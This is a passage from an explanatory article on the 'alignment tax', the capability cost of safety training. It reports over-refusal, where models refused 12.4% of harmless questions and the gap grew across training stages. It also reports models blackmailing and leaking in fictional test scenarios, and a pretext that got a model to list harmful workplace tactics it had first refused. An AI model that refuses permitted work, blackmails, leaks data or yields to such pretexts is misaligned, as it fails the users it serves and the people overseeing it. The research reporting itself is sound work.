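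Capability, as measured by MMLU and GPQA, had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models but only −0.16 across 40, which weakens the suggestion that smarter models behave worse. Models with similar capability scores still differed in safety, and much of the difference depended on which company built them. *PropensityBench* (2025) likewise found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's popularity with users and its safety when it had the chance to use dangerous tools.

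Over-refusal also seems to depend less on a model's size than on its training. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested models on questions about 16 countries. Models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the harmless ones. Across 17 models, the gap between these rates had no clear relation to size (a correlation of 0.17, well within chance). In two model families with several published training stages, the gap grew at each stage, from supervised fine-tuning to preference training to reinforcement learning.

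These comparisons weaken the case that scaling alone makes models safe. They are also weak evidence that safety must reduce capability, since safety depends so much on the developer's choices that better ones may improve it.

### Costs that are the purpose of the measure

Some safety measures are meant to remove capabilities. Ren and colleagues did not debate whether safety from weapons knowledge conflicts with capability, because the aim is to restrict specific capabilities. One way to tell an intended loss from a side effect is to ask whether restoring the lost ability would also restore the danger. By that test, Llama's weaker instruction-following was a side effect, and the loss of expert virology knowledge was intended.

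A side effect may still be hard to avoid. Adversarial training is not meant to make classifiers mislabel ordinary photographs, and the wide separation between classes suggests that a classifier could be both accurate and robust. But no training run has produced a robust classifier that matches the accuracy of the best ordinary ones. An intended loss may be small for most users. The negative-tax argument applies mainly to side effects, because gains elsewhere can outweigh an intended loss in an average score but do not help the virologist.

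*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) considers whether an intelligent enough system could help a virologist without helping an attacker. It begins with an everyday example of the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to suggest ways to make a coworker unhappy, but it listed likely tactics when the user claimed to expect such treatment from a coworker. An attacker could get the same list by making the same claim.

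The team modelled the problem as a game between a defender and an attacker in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Both know the rules but lack the computing power to find their best strategies. The AI can find either player's best strategy but must give both players the same advice. In a large game, the hard part of finding a best strategy is identifying which options are worth using at all. The defender's best strategy reveals these options, and the attacker can then find their own best strategy by solving a set of linear equations. Advice that always gives the defender a best strategy therefore always gives the attacker one too, provided the attacker can compute at least as much as the defender.

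Secret information leads to a similar result. Suppose a treasure lies in one of two places, each player picks a place, and they split the treasure if both find it. Without advice, each gets half of it on average. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, the defender always finds it and shares it half the time, for an average of three-quarters. If the AI tells both, they always share it and each gets half.

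The result shows that an AI cannot help the defender perfectly and also provide any protection against the attacker, but it does not show how much protection the AI could provide by helping the defender slightly less. In another of the team's games, revealing part of the information helps the defender but not the attacker. The result also does not apply to the many real questions that are not contests. Most important, the proof assumes that the AI cannot tell who is asking, so it does not cover an AI that advises only the defender. Proposals to give approved virologists a fully capable model are based on this exception.

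### The tax as an angle

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, tries to derive the size of the tax from a model's activations. The theory assumes that safety corresponds to a direction in activation space, as the refusal feature does, and that each capability does too. Training shifts the activations by some amount δ, whose length cannot exceed a budget B. The safety gain is how far δ moves along the safety direction v, and the capability change is how far it moves along the capability direction c:

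safety gain = v · δ

capability change = c · δ

tax rate τ = the squared length of the part of v that lies within the capability directions

With one capability, τ is the square of v · c, where both have length 1. Take activations of two numbers, with v = (1, 0), c = (−0.6, 0.8) and a budget of 10. The overlap v · c is −0.6, so τ is 0.36. Three ways of spending the budget are:

| Shift δ | Safety gain | Capability change |
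|---|---|---|
| (8, 6) | 8 | 0 |
| (9.6, 2.8) | 9.6 | −3.5 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | −6 |

The first row shows the most safety available without any loss, which is always B × √(1 − τ), here 10 × 0.8. Each further step costs more than the last. Going from 8 to 9.6 costs 2.2 points of capability per point of safety, and the final 0.4 costs about 6 per point. Plotting the best safety gain for every capability change traces part of an ellipse:

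safety gain = (capability change × cos α) + sin α × √(B² − capability change²)

Here α is the angle between the two directions. The rising cost resembles the results for blended Llama models and for adversarial training, although many other theories would predict the same shape.

By Young's formula, a tax rate of 1 for a single capability means that the safety and capability directions are either opposite or the same. If they are opposite, any safety gain requires a loss of capability, which is how the paper explains a tax rate of 1. If they are the same, every gain in safety brings an equal gain in capability. Changing c to (0.6, 0.8) leaves τ at 0.36, but the shift (10, 0) now raises capability by 6. Squaring the overlap removes its sign, so the tax rate measures only how tightly safety and a capability are linked. Young has a result on negative taxes, but the tax rate cannot distinguish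 them from positive ones.

### What the theory predicts for larger models

Young divides the overlap into two parts. One comes from the tasks themselves. Persuasive writing and manipulation both require modelling a reader's beliefs, and Young expects this overlap to remain at any scale. The other part arises because a network has to fit many unrelated features into a limited number of dimensions, so some end up pointing in similar directions by accident. For randomly placed features, the average tax rate is roughly

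τ = τ₀ + m ÷ d

where τ₀ is the permanent part, m the number of unrelated capabilities and d the number of dimensions.

With τ₀ = 0.2, 400 such capabilities and 4,000 dimensions, the tax rate is 0.3. Doubling the dimensions lowers it to 0.25 and raises the safety available without loss from 84% to 87% of the maximum. If the number of capabilities also doubles, both figures stay at their original values. Young predicts that the tax on arithmetic and translation will fade as models widen, while the tax on persuasive writing and chemistry will level off. A developer could test this prediction by measuring the tax on each task across a family of models of different widths.

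Young has not tested these predictions and treats earlier findings that fit the theory as illustrations. One is that Niu and colleagues reported small capability losses, which Young reads as a sign that the tax rate is low. But their null-space method holds capability nearly fixed by design, so a high tax rate would show up mainly as a smaller gain in safety. Their finding that protecting more general examples made the models less safe is better support for the theory.

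Other evidence challenges the assumption that safety has its own direction. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, studied five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. They identified the main directions in which alignment training had changed the weights, then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics problems or harmful answers. Keeping only the part of a fine-tuning update along those directions preserved more of both the mathematical skill and the harmfulness than keeping a random part of the same size.

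They also trained on a mixture containing one-fifth harmful data and removed the same directions from the update. Mathematical skill fell faster than with random removal, and harmfulness fell at about the same rate. Tests on activations found no separate region for harmful prompts either. If safety is this entangled with general learning, the tax rate may be far from zero. But the experiments mostly concern weights and later fine-tuning, and do not measure Young's angles.

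The theory also covers only small changes near the starting model. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) studies the reverse problem, fine-tuning that erodes safety, and proves that an update can start at right angles to a protected skill and still curve into it. Early in training, the damage grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time could multiply the damage by 16. Projection methods that look safe after a short run could therefore do harm in a longer one. Young also excludes attackers who search for the worst input, which leaves out adversarial training and much of the work on jailbreaks, and expects the tax to be higher against such attackers.

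Direct measurements of scaling track how the effort of safety training grows with model size, not how much capability the training removes. Canale reanalysed experiments on small language models used as classifiers and found that the compute needed to push attack success below 10% grew as model size to the power 0.60. A model ten times larger would need about four times as much, which is a smaller share of its training compute. For correcting sycophancy the exponent was 0.89, too uncertain to distinguish from 1, at which the share would stay constant. Canale also proves that when several risks need correcting, the one whose compute requirement grows fastest eventually dominates the total, so the total share might not fall even if most risks scale favourably.

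### Assuming a loss or measuring it

Surveys disagree about how to treat the question. The 2025 survey of reasoning models by Wang and colleagues defines the safety tax as a loss of capability that "inevitably" follows from fine-tuning on safety data. This definition assumes the loss is unavoidable, which the null-space results on Qwen already contradict, since nearly every score held steady.

*EvalSafetyGap* more cautiously presents its own "Alignment Trilemma" between effective optimisation, faithful goals and robust behaviour as a checklist, and accepts that one method could improve all three. It recommends that every report on a defence put harmful answers, usefulness on harmless tasks, over-refusal and added computation in one table, and state whether attackers could adapt. Such a table would show whether a defence improved or reduced capability.

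### Competition between developers

The essay on negative taxes describes a best case in which a technique eliminates the risk of human extinction and improves capability so much that nobody can compete without it. The essay cites RLHF as evidence that this can happen, because even companies that seem to care little about alignment adopted it. But companies adopted RLHF because it makes better products, and it does not eliminate the risk. One reader argued instead that RLHF makes AI more valuable and so encourages companies to build more of it before anyone has solved the underlying problem.

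*Alignment Pretraining* more modestly proposes adding synthetic documents about AI to the existing training data. The method needs no new algorithm and had only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The paper expects this to make adoption more likely, but did not study whether developers would adopt the method.

A developer could use Young's theory to predict which abilities are at risk before an expensive training run, but Young does not predict whether a company would accept the loss if its rivals did not. Canale does not say how the burden grows for today's leading models.

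Ren and colleagues warn that public or regulatory pressure also gives companies an incentive to report higher scores on safety benchmarks that mostly track capability. A company can then appear to be investing in safety when it has only built a larger model.
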